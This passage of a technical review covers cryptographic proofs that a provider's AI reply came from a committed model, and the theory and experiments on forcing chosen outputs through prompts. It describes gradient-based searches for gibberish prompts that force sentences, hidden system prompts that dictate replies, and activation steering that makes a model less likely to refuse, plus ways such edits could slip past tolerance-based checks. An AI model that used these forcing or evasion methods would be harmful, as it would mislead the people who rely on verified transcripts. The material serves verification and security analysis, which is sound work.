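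Song tested more extensively for false alarms, checking 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic and 1.96 million rows of other operations across five models, and found no honest result outside the tolerance. These checks are too few to confirm Song's target of at most about one failed proof per million honest replies. A true failure rate of 0.8 per million checks could still produce no failures in this many checks. At that rate, with 315 samples per reply and independent failures, one honest reply in 4,000 would fail. The argument for the target instead depends on published rounding limits for every operation, which a provider's software has to stay within.

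The first version also excludes user-chosen sampling settings, lists of token probabilities, and content from other models, such as summaries of hidden reasoning. A user who sets the temperature would have to give up that control to get a proof.

### Should providers serve the whole-number model?

Song's main objection to FlashProve and similar systems is that they prove runs of a whole-number model that providers do not serve. Solberg's design implies that providers could answer this objection by serving that model. The proof would then apply exactly to the reply the customer receives.

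A provider that served the ordinary model and later tried to prove the reply with Sable's whole-number version would often fail, because the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B agree on the most probable token at only 86.3% of positions in encyclopedia text. If disagreements were independent and equally common in replies, the two versions' greedy replies would match through the first ten tokens 23% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because models' own replies are usually more predictable than encyclopedia text, but long replies would still often diverge.

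A whole-number model's replies can differ from the original's without being worse. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has an 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, and Solberg attributes about a third of that increase to 8-bit rounding in the attention step. For the two Qwen3 models, scores stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the 16-bit originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Distributing the rounding error better in the attention step removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B, without making the proofs require more computation. Many providers already accept some loss of quality when they quantize their models, so this loss alone seems unlikely to rule out the approach.

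The practical obstacle is the serving software. Song wants providers to keep their existing optimizations, including fast attention programs, shared batches and stored results for repeated prompt openings. Solberg's approach requires a new engine with one fixed set of rounding rules, which a large provider would have to use for all the traffic it might want to prove. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the startup Attestable also converts matrix products to whole numbers but calls this a temporary limitation.

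Serving the whole-number model would also largely remove the leak through failed proofs that Song describes, and it would let anyone with the weights repeat a run exactly on other hardware.

Solberg's approach is stronger for disputes over a particular sentence because a single wrong token makes the statement false, but the provider has to adopt it before the disputed conversation. Song's approach suits customers who want to know whether a provider routinely substitutes a cheaper model, and it puts less demand on the provider's existing servers.

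### Hash functions and the weaknesses found in 2026

These systems depend on hash functions. Sable uses SHA-256 for the weight commitment and the sampling seed, and BLAKE3 for its hash trees and random challenges. FlashProve uses BLAKE2b for its trees. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses that their models had found. It is unclear whether any of these weaknesses affects SHA-256, BLAKE3 or BLAKE2b. All three proof systems date from November, so their security arguments predate the statement.

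The damage would depend on the kind of weakness. If a prover could find two inputs with the same hash, it could commit to one set of values and later open another. If it could control the output of the hash, it could choose its own challenges and pass checks on false results. A faster way to search for lucky challenges would matter less. By Solberg's bound, a forger with $2^{64}$ hash calculations has about a 1 in 700 billion chance of success. Making the search 1,000 times faster would raise that to about 1 in 700 million.

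For Sable's challenges, Solberg feeds data through BLAKE3's inner function in a simpler sequence than standard BLAKE3 uses, which takes fewer steps per challenge. The security argument assumes that the inner function is ideal, as BLAKE3's own analysis does, but a flaw in that function might affect the simpler sequence and standard BLAKE3 differently.

Providers could replace a broken hash function and publish new weight commitments, but proofs that relied on the old function would be much weaker evidence unless an outsider had recorded them before anyone could exploit the flaw.

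### Comparison

The costs below come from different models and hardware, so they indicate scale and do not rank the systems.

| System | What a proof covers | Measured cost | Secrecy | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | By default, one greedy token after a given text; optionally, every token of a stored reply under a looser rule; at most 1,024 tokens | About 9 GPU-seconds per window in a batch of 24; 18.78 MB; 17 to 21 seconds to check | Hides the weights, for about 16 million requests per commitment | Secure hash functions; running code that matches the Lean-checked protocol |
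| Sable | Every token of a reply, including seeded sampling and the stopping rule; tested up to 16,384 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B; 134.8 MiB; 19 seconds to check | None; about 19,000 proofs reveal the weights | Secure hash functions; a trustworthy source for the weight commitment; a provider that serves the whole-number model |
| FlashProve-Next | By default, less than half of the computation and less than half of the tokens break the rules | 450 seconds and 8 MiB for Qwen3-0.6B in the weaker mode; no complete result for a large model | Designed to hide weights, system prompts and reasoning | Secure hash functions; accurate rounding limits; cheating that affects a large share of the computation |

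## Which outputs a prompt can force, in theory

None of these proof systems restricts the choice of prompt, so someone can search for a prompt that makes the model write a chosen sentence, run the model on it, and get a valid proof. Under greedy decoding, a prompt that works during the search works again in the proven run. With sampling, the client's nonce brings a new seed, so the prompt has to make the sentence probable and not just possible. A proven output is weaker evidence about the model if prompts can force almost any text than if they can force only a few.

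### The reachable set

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat prompting as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs bring a system such as an aircraft into a desired state. Their input has two parts: a fixed text $x_0$, and up to $k$ free tokens $u$ in front of it. The model decodes greedily. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of the free tokens produces:

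$$\mathcal{R}^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k, \text{ the model continues } u + x_0 \text{ with } y \,\}.$$

Suppose $x_0$ is "Is the bridge safe?" and the model would normally answer "Yes". If adding the free tokens "Reply only with Perhaps." makes it answer "Perhaps", then "Perhaps" is in the reachable set for any $k$ large enough to fit that instruction. The definition excludes the trivial case where the user types the output in the model's place, but it allows a prompt that contains the desired text and asks the model to repeat it.

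Finding a prompt that produces a text shows that the text is in the set, but a failed search does not show that it is outside, because a better search might succeed. Bhargava and colleagues therefore also looked for a mathematical condition that rules outputs out.

### A bound for one attention layer

At each position, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each position it can attend to. Some of these vectors come from the fixed text and the others from the free tokens. If the fixed text shifts the average away from the desired output, the free tokens have to offset that shift, and each can contribute only a limited amount.

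Let $Y^*$ be the desired output, and let $b_i$ be the length of the part of the layer's output at position $i$ that is at right angles to $Y^*$ when the layer sees only the fixed text. Bhargava and colleagues proved that no $k$ free tokens can produce $Y^*$ if, at any position,

$$b_i > k\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}} .$$

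$M_u$ and $M_x$ are the maximum lengths of the free and fixed token vectors. The three values of $\sigma$ are the largest factors by which the layer's query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector, and $d_{\text{key}}$ is the dimension of the key vectors. $e^\alpha$ is the largest weight a free token can get before the layer scales the weights to add up to 1, and $g_i$ is the sum of the unscaled weights on the fixed tokens.

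For example, suppose the fixed text alone gives the output (3, 4) and the desired output points along the first axis. The free tokens must then cancel the second component, which is 4. With $\gamma = 0.5$, seven free tokens can cancel at most 3.5, so they cannot reach the target. Eight tokens might reach it, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

The theorem assumes a limit on the length of the free tokens' vectors and covers a single attention layer, whereas Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with other operations in between. It also concerns one exact output vector, while a forger only needs the right token to rank first, and many vectors lead to the same token. The bound can also be very loose because it grows exponentially with $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10$, $e^\alpha$ is about 22,000. The theorem explains why longer prompts have more influence, but nobody can use it to show that a real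 model will never answer "Perhaps".

### Reaching a meaning instead of a wording

A forger may care only about an output's meaning, not its exact words. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, define a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent, such as "The bridge is not safe" and "No, it is unsafe". They consider only sentences that someone could have put together from pieces of text on the Internet. They call a model well trained if every sentence it produces with probability above some threshold is of this kind.

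Soatto and colleagues distinguish reachability from controllability. At a high enough temperature, a model can reach any sentence with some tiny probability. The model is controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes it produce that sentence almost certainly. They conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable in the space of meanings.

This conclusion depends on the postulate that the model's map from meanings to meanings is "effectively a bijection", so that each meaning has exactly one meaning that leads to it. The sufficient condition for controlling the last few tokens is similarly demanding. With the rest of the context fixed, the model's next step must be a one-to-one function of a single earlier token, and it must cover every possible result. Real models often give the same next word after many different inputs, so they are unlikely to meet this condition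 for actual tokens.

Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction to meaningful sentences excludes unusual inputs. A person searching for a prompt can use gibberish, and Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot predict which outputs a model reaches from gibberish.

### Counting the prompts

A much simpler argument applies to every model. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one output. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, there are $V^k$ ways to fill $k$ free positions, so these prompts can produce at most $V^k$ different outputs. There are $V^n$ texts of $n$ tokens. The share of them that is reachable is therefore at most

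$$\frac{V^k}{V^n} = V^{k-n}.$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, ten free tokens and texts of 20 tokens, this is $128{,}000^{-10}$, or about $10^{-51}$.

Sampling changes little, because for any one prompt at most 100 replies can each have a probability of 1% or more. At most about $10^{-49}$ of all 20-token texts therefore have a ten-token prompt that makes them this likely. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of this kind for all transformers, the type of network used in current language models. If the prompt is sufficiently shorter than the answer, at least one answer of that length cannot be produced.

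These numbers give little protection in practice, because nearly all the unreachable texts are gibberish. If about ten tokens make sense at each position of an ordinary text, there are $10^{20}$ sensible texts of 20 tokens. There are $10^{51}$ prompts of ten tokens, or $10^{31}$ for each sensible text. The counting argument would rule out some sensible texts only if more than about 358 tokens made sense at each position on average.

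The bound sets no limit on short answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000 possible one-token replies, and a single free token in the prompt gives just as many prompts. For longer replies, a forger can use a longer prompt. An instruction to repeat a 20-token sentence has more than 20 tokens, and the bound excludes nothing when the prompt has at least as many free tokens as the reply ($k \ge n$).

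The number of possible prompts limits how precisely a short prompt can dictate a long reply. Each free token gives the forger at most 17 bits of choice. With ten sensible choices per token, there are $10^{300}$ sensible texts of 300 tokens, so a forger would need at least 59 free tokens to reach all of them. If a ten-token prompt leads to a detailed 300-token reply under greedy decoding, the forger chose among at most $2^{170}$ replies, and the model and the fixed text determined everything else.

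### Prompt length and the difficulty of the search

Yu and colleagues also show that, for a given model and a sufficiently long answer, a much shorter prompt barely changes the average log-probability per token. They calculate each token's probability given the correct tokens before it, so a short prompt can still have a large effect on the reply as a whole. For example, if the prompt changes the first word from "No" to "Yes", the model continues from "Yes" and the rest of the reply may need no further influence from the prompt, so the meaning is reversed even though the average hardly changes.

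Very long prompts have the opposite effect. If such a prompt makes an answer probable for one question, it makes that answer almost as probable for every other question with the same length and last token. A forger who controlled a long hidden system prompt could then get the same answer to nearly any visible question. The theorem does not give the prompt length needed for a particular commercial model. People routinely get different answers to different questions about the same long document, so the effect presumably does not hold in this form at the prompt lengths people use.

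A prompt that forces a given reply may exist and still be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt within a length limit forces a given greedy reply, even for a single question. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly by running the model, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns logic puzzles into specially built transformers, so it concerns the hardest cases and does not show that the search is hard for an ordinary model and a short sentence. Searches on real models often succeed.

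### Tokens that can never come first

A model's final layer can make some tokens impossible to choose under greedy decoding. The layer's matrix has one row per token, but in Qwen2.5-32B all 152,064 logits are computed from only 5,120 internal numbers, so the logits cannot vary independently.

In a toy model with two internal numbers and four tokens, the rows are (2, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 2) for "No", (−1, −2) for "Perhaps" and (0, 0) for "Unsure". If the internal numbers are 1 and 1, the logits are 2, 1, −3 and 0. The row for "Unsure" is the average of the other three, so its logit is always the average of theirs, and an average can't be higher than all the numbers it comes from. No prompt can therefore make "Unsure" the single most likely token. The model can still sample it, with a probability of at most one in four at a temperature of 1.

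In 2020, Demeter and colleagues showed that a token can never come first if its row lies inside the shape spanned by the other tokens' rows, and found evidence of such tokens in small language models. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022), Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez extended the analysis to models that add a fixed number to each logit. For each token, they searched for internal numbers that put it first. If a quick search failed, they used an exact method that either finds such numbers or proves that none exist.

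"Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" tested seven language models and 143 translation models for tokens that can never be the top prediction, whatever the model's internal numbers. Only 13 models had any, all of them translation models, and the tokens were mostly rare or garbled. This limit is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from forcing an ordinary word. However, a token that passes the test may still have no prompt that forces it, because the test allows any internal numbers, including ones that no prompt produces.

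### What a prefix can change in an attention layer

Another limit comes from how attention divides its weights. Suppose a position gives weights of 0.75 to "bridge" and 0.25 to "safe". Someone adds a prefix, which takes 60% of the attention. The two words now get 0.3 and 0.1, still in a ratio of three to one. The prefix adds new scores to the total but does not change the scores of the words already there. If $o$ is the layer's output without the prefix, $v'_j$ the vector that prefix position $j$ contributes, and $a_j$ its share of the attention, the new output is

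$$o' = \Big(1 - \sum_j a_j\Big)\, o + \sum_j a_j v'_j .$$

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) concludes that a prefix cannot change the relative attention over the content and can only shift a layer's output in some direction. Retraining the weights can change the attention as well as shift the output, so prompts and prefixes are strictly less powerful than full retraining.

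This limit is weaker than it may seem. The ratio stays the same only if the vectors for "bridge" and "safe" do. In a model with many layers, the prefix shifts the first layer's output, which is the second layer's input, so the ratios can change from the second layer on. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes changed the attention pattern considerably, and longer prefixes changed it more. A forger also doesn't need a particular attention pattern, because a shift in the output may be enough to make another token the most likely.

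### Results that prompting can do anything

Several theorems appear to show that a prompt can make a model compute almost anything, but most of them allow *soft prompts*, which feed the model arbitrary vectors (lists of numbers) in place of tokens. An ordinary prompt of real tokens, called a *hard prompt*, can use only the 152,064 vectors in the model's embedding table.

*Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) asked whether prompting can change a trained model's behavior arbitrarily. According to a 2025 review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, the paper found that suitable prefix vectors let a transformer approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. One attention head per layer is enough, but the number of layers must grow in proportion to the sequence length. The review lists approximating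 discrete functions as an open question.

Hsu and Lai (2026) show in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single untrained attention layer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of smooth functions, given a soft prompt calculated for that function. The layer then works like a standard statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values at nearby points. Greater accuracy requires a longer prompt, larger numbers in the prompt or a wider network. Since the network has learned nothing, everything specific to the task comes from the prompt, so this kind of result is little evidence of which replies a trained model would give to a text prompt.

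Other theorems assume that the researcher can design the model. For example, *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that short prompts can make an eight-layer transformer approximate continuous functions when a special function is built into its first layer. Yu and colleagues point out that such results do not contradict their own negative results, which concern hard prompts and hold for every transformer.

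*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) comes closest to models in use. It proves that, for almost all weights, a standard transformer can produce any chosen output vectors if given the right input vectors. The proof relies on a limit to how much each block can change its input. A block adds a correction to its input, and the correction has a maximum size because the block normalizes the input before calculating it. Suppose the input and output are single numbers, the correction is at most 5 in either direction, and the desired output is 12. An input of 7 gives at most 12, and an input of 17 gives at least 12. The output changes continuously with the input, so some input from 7 to 17 gives exactly 12. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer extends this argument to any number of dimensions.

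In a demonstration, suitable input vectors made GPT-2's last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The sentence cannot have been in the model's training data, because GPT-2 dates from 2019. Jiang and Haghtalab state that the theorem does not directly apply to ordinary prompts, because tokens can supply only a fixed set of vectors and the model's output tokens become part of its input. Solberg's proof system ties the input vectors to the tokens and to the committed embedding table, so a run on arbitrary vectors would not give a valid proof.

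Training also limits what ordinary prompts can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. A prompt made of earlier flips can make the model predict as if the coin were fair, or as if it landed heads 80% of the time. It cannot make the model predict optimally for a coin that has one of two known biases, because more flips only narrow the estimate around a single bias. Soft prompts improved the predictions in experiments but did not overcome this limit. A forger may therefore be able to force a particular reply but not every pattern of probabilities.

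### Each prompt leaves its own internal state

Many prompts lead to the reply "Yes", so you can't tell from the reply which prompt the model received, but you nearly always can from the model's internal values. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one over the random weights at the start of training, two different prompts give different internal states at the last token.

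Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two states as a function of the weights. The model's operations are smooth enough that this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, much as $x^2 - 1$ is zero only at two points on a line. They construct weights for which the states differ, so the function is not zero for all weights. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of giving equal states, and they show that any finite number of ordinary training steps preserves this property. Someone could still deliberately build an exception, for example by giving two tokens the same vector.

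The proof assumes exact real numbers, which computers do not use. A state of 5,120 numbers with 16 bits each has at most $2^{81{,}920}$ possible values. Qwen's vocabulary allows more prompts than that at a length of about 4,760 tokens, so some of those prompts must share a final state. Nikolaou and colleagues found no matching states, however, when they compared about five billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a match. Their tests of models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights also found no match.

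They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the states at every position of one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until the state matches, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts for GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. Recovering a prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the full list of next-token probabilities also differs for each prompt, with the same reservation about rounding.

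A complete execution trace begins with the input tokens, so it already identifies the prompt. The theorem matters when a verifier sees only part of the trace. A prover that hands over exact internal states from one layer almost certainly can't pass them off as the result of a different prompt. But releasing those states to prove a reply would also reveal the provider's system prompt to anyone with the weights, which is a reason to prove the run in zero knowledge instead. Like TOPLOC's fingerprints, the states do not reveal who chose the tokens.

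### Edited internal states

Someone who runs the model can also change its internal values directly. In activation steering, the operator adds a fixed list of numbers to the values at some layer, for example to make the model more agreeable or less likely to refuse. The weights and the visible prompt stay the same. The operator could then claim that the reply came from an ordinary run, perhaps with a different prompt.

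Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt gives exactly the internal states produced by editing a model's activations. Prompts are discrete, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and an edited state is nearly always somewhere between them. This holds for random edits and for the usual method, which takes the average difference between the states for two groups of prompts. An operator could calculate an edit that matches another prompt's state at one position, but the states would almost surely differ at the next position.

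The tests used three models with 0.5 billion to about 1 billion parameters. SIPIT recovered prompts from the internal states of ordinary runs but failed at the first token of every edited run. Choosing the nearest token at each position usually recovered the original prompt, and running that prompt gave the normal reply, without the effect of the edit. Another test put up to 64 examples of the desired behavior into the prompt. With 32 or more examples, the model started to behave as it did after the edit, but its internal states moved further from the edited ones.

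The theorem covers only internal states, although the paper states that no prompt reproduces the behavior of an edited model. A prompt can lead to the same words through different states, so an output obtained by editing may still be reachable with a prompt. This matters in disputes about text because anyone who found such a prompt could produce the output in a genuine run with a valid proof.

The verifier doesn't need the theorem when a proof covers every step, as Solberg's does. An edited value does not follow from the layer's input and the committed weights, so the proof would fail. Checks with a tolerance are less certain to catch an edit. The theorem rules out only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close an edited state can come to an ordinary one, so a small edit could stay within the margins that TOPLOC allows for rounding. The theorem's proof also does not cover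 rounded arithmetic, although a test with a 4-bit model gave similar results. Proofs based on random samples can miss even a large edit to a single layer, because every later layer computes correctly from the edited values.

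## Which outputs have been forced in experiments

The simplest way to make a model produce a text is to ask for it. A model given the prompt "Repeat this sentence: The bridge is unsafe" will usually comply. If the instruction is in a hidden system prompt, a reader of the transcript sees only the question "Is the bridge safe?" and the reply. Researchers have measured how reliably models copy text on request, and how often a prompt that doesn't contain the text can produce it.

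### Copying on request

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters and told them to output the string and nothing else. They ran 50 trials for each length and type of string and counted only perfect copies as correct. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but did much worse on long runs of the same letter, where some copies went far past the end and others stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 69 of 250 trials when the string was one repeated letter and in 43 of 250 when the runs averaged about 100 letters, but never with random letters.

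Models struggle to copy repeated patterns even when no single letter dominates. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on strings built from two symbols, 128 to 4,095 units long, with recurring short sequences. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. The models also made many mistakes when rewriting 200 to 500 measurements of a repeating signal as a Python list.

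Wen and colleagues suggest that models copy partly by matching context, which means finding the last few tokens they have written in the source and copying whatever comes next. If a report contains "the bridge is closed" in one place and "the bridge is safe" in another, a model that relied only on the words "the bridge is" could copy the wrong ending. Counting positions would solve this problem, and both groups proved that a network with two layers can do it, but training does not reliably teach it. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models only to copy, using the most common way of encoding positions. On strings of about 2,000 characters, these models copied 97% of random strings, 81% of moderately repetitive ones and 26% of those made of one repeated character.

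Rare copying errors also add up. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes how exact copying seems to collapse beyond a certain length even though the error rate per token stays small. A model that copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time will copy 300 tokens perfectly 74% of the time, but 3,000 tokens only 5% of the time. One of Guo's experimental models predicted 99% of the characters correctly in moderately repetitive 2,000-character strings but got no string entirely right.

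None of this would hinder someone who wants a false sentence about a bridge, since ordinary sentences are short and rarely repetitive, but it could hinder someone who wants a long table of invented measurements. If the model reproduces the wanted text and then keeps writing, the result is a different reply, so a proof that covers the stopping rule would not support the shorter text.

### Words that models cannot repeat

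Some short strings are hard for a model to copy because they almost never appear in its training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training, from a separate, smaller collection of text, as Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*. A username that appears thousands of times in that collection can become a token even if it is almost absent from the training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp". The vocabulary also keeps fragments from intermediate steps in building it, such as " TheNitrome", which is part of the longer token " TheNitromeFan" and rarely occurs without the rest.

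Training lowers a token's score whenever it is not the right answer. A token that is never the right answer ends up with a very low score in every context, and a request to repeat it may not raise the score enough for the model to output it. To find such tokens, Land and Bartolo used the model's weights to pick the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, then tried several prompts that should make the model repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% with every prompt. In most models, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this condition.

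*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found many more failures than earlier tests. It asked ten open-weight models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies and required an exact match. Qwen3.8-27B failed on 16,884 of 248,320 entries (6.8%), and the worst model, an older Mistral, failed on 9.6%. Much of the difference from the earlier figures comes from the criterion. Tang and colleagues made one greedy attempt per token, so a token counted as a failure even if another prompt would have worked, and they included character fragments, which Land and Bartolo had left out.

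A model that fails to repeat a token can often write the same string if the input splits it into smaller tokens. One of the failing tokens in Qwen3.8-27B is "rastructure", a fragment of "Infrastructure". Tang and colleagues replaced such tokens in the input with other tokens that spell the same text, which fixed 82% of the repetition failures on average. Ordinary users can't choose the tokens, because the software splits the text automatically, but they can spell a word out or insert spaces. The strings that the model still can't write are mostly odd fragments that a forger would have little reason to want.

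### Forcing a single token with a short prompt

A prompt that quotes the desired text is easy to recognize, so researchers have also searched for short prompts that produce a text without necessarily containing it. Bhargava and colleagues did this for single tokens with Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, three models from 2023. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, put up to ten tokens of their choice in front, and checked whether the model's most probable next token was the one they wanted.

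They tried short prompts first. For one to three tokens, they used a simple greedy search of their own. For four, six, eight and ten tokens, they used a method called greedy coordinate gradient. It starts with an arbitrary prompt and uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, to find promising replacements for single tokens. It then tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. This method requires the model's weights, so nobody can run it directly on a closed model.

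In a test with 5,000 passages, the researchers could force the word that actually came next in the article more than 97% of the time, using at most ten free tokens. This is the easiest target, because the model often gives that word a high probability anyway. For 25 passages, they also tried to force each of the model's 75 most probable tokens, and succeeded at least 85% of the time with every model. In the bridge example, "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps" would all be among those 75.

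The hardest test used targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from the most to the least likely token. On Falcon-7b, the search succeeded for 46.43% of them. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four free tokens or fewer. Among the targets the search could force, the number of free tokens needed hardly depended on the target's original rank. A token's original probability is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to force.

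The other 54% may still be reachable, since a failed search does not prove that a token is unreachable. The newer models in Tang's test repeated more than 90% of their vocabularies when asked to. Falcon's task was harder, though, because the target had to come directly after an unrelated Wikipedia passage.

### From one token to a sentence

Whole sentences are harder to force. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used the same search method to find 20-token prompts for Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of chat models from 2023. Their harmless targets were 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines and 200 first sentences of business emails. They counted an attempt as successful if the greedy reply contained the exact target.

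| Target | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| Email sentences | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |

The prompts look like gibberish. One mixes fragments such as "wiki" and "Minnesota" with brackets and punctuation, and Llama 2 outputs in response a correct sentence about Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis. On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also occur in the target.

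Success depended heavily on the target's length. The search worked 91% of the time on Vicuna and 71% on the smaller Llama model for targets of up to ten tokens, but less than 20% and 10% of the time, respectively, for targets of more than 22 tokens. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first few words of the reply, after which the model's own words increasingly determine what follows. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on Llama 2 7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines. For random strings of tokens, the search worked less than 3% of the time.

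Some failures were near misses, such as a sentence about the right album title but the wrong band. A forger who cares only about the meaning might accept some of these, so these rates understate that forger's chances. Several successful replies went on after the target sentence, so the rates overstate the chances of a forger who needs the reply to end there, which would require controlling the stop token as well.

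A prompt that forces a sentence under greedy decoding can still fail almost every time under sampling. With the gibberish prompts, the tokens of the Wikipedia sentences had an average negative log-probability of 0.60 on Llama 2 7B. A 20-token sentence with that average has a probability of $e^{-12}$, or about six in a million.

Plain requests to repeat the sentence did worse on Llama 2 7B, with an average loss of 1.9 nats per token, but better on Vicuna, with 0.09. At a loss of 0.09, a 20-token sentence has a probability of about 17%. The Llama chat model may have done worse because it gave probability to openings like "Sure! Here's the sentence". Current models follow formatting instructions far more closely, as their near-perfect copies of random letters show.

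The gibberish prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful ones, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. A forger would therefore need to know the rest of the input exactly, including any system prompt the provider adds. All these figures come from models released in 2023, and nobody appears to have published the same measurements by target length for the leading models of 2026.

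For texts that developers train a model to refuse, resistance is partial.

### The shortest prompt for a given text

A forger wants any prompt that works, but the length of the shortest one shows how much of the text came from the model. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed this as a test of whether a model has memorized a text. They divide the length of the text $y$ by the length of the shortest prompt $x^*$ that produces it under greedy decoding:

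$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}.$$

If a prompt of eight tokens is enough to produce a quotation of 24 tokens, the ratio of output to prompt length is 3. Schwarzschild and colleagues take a ratio above 1, meaning the prompt is shorter than the text, as a sign that the model has stored the text in its weights.

Nobody can test every possible prompt, so the researchers approximated the shortest one that forces a given output. They started with five random tokens and ran the gradient-based search. If the search succeeded, they removed one token and tried again. If it failed, they added five. The result is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt. They ran most of the tests on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 with public training data.

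- For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, they never found a prompt shorter than the string.
- For sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training, they never found one either.
- For famous quotations, they found a shorter prompt almost half the time on the model with 1.4 billion parameters, and larger models did better.
- For ordinary Wikipedia sentences from the training data, they sometimes succeeded, mostly with stock phrases that appear all over the Internet.

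With Llama 2, two extra tokens after the request "Give me a famous quote" were enough to select one particular quotation.

The results for random strings fit the counting argument, since there are far fewer short prompts than longer strings. The news sentences are more informative for disputes about transcripts, because a model that produces a sentence about a new event word for word probably received most of its content, in some form, in the prompt.

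This rule has exceptions. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that "count from 1 to 1000" produces a very long text that the model need not have memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) also reports prompts that are shorter than the text they produce, even though that text is from outside the training data. In one of its two examples, a 22-token prompt produces a 23-token text, and the search accepted only prompts that would reproduce the text with high probability even under sampling. Some of the prompts reuse words from the target, which is allowed when calculating the ratio. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of memorization, while a detailed paragraph from a three-word prompt is much stronger evidence that the model supplied the content.

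### What a trained vector can hold

The limits on short prompts almost disappear if a researcher can feed the model arbitrary vectors instead of text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. One vector was enough to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. With 16 vectors, the small model Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

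The amount of information in a vector explains why this is possible. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each has 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the vector has room for

$$\frac{32{,}768}{\log_2 128{,}256} \approx 1{,}931 \text{ tokens}.$$

Only someone who runs the model can use this capacity, because it requires inserting a trained vector (a soft prompt) directly. Such a vector will almost never match the vector of a real token, so a person cannot enter it by typing a prompt.

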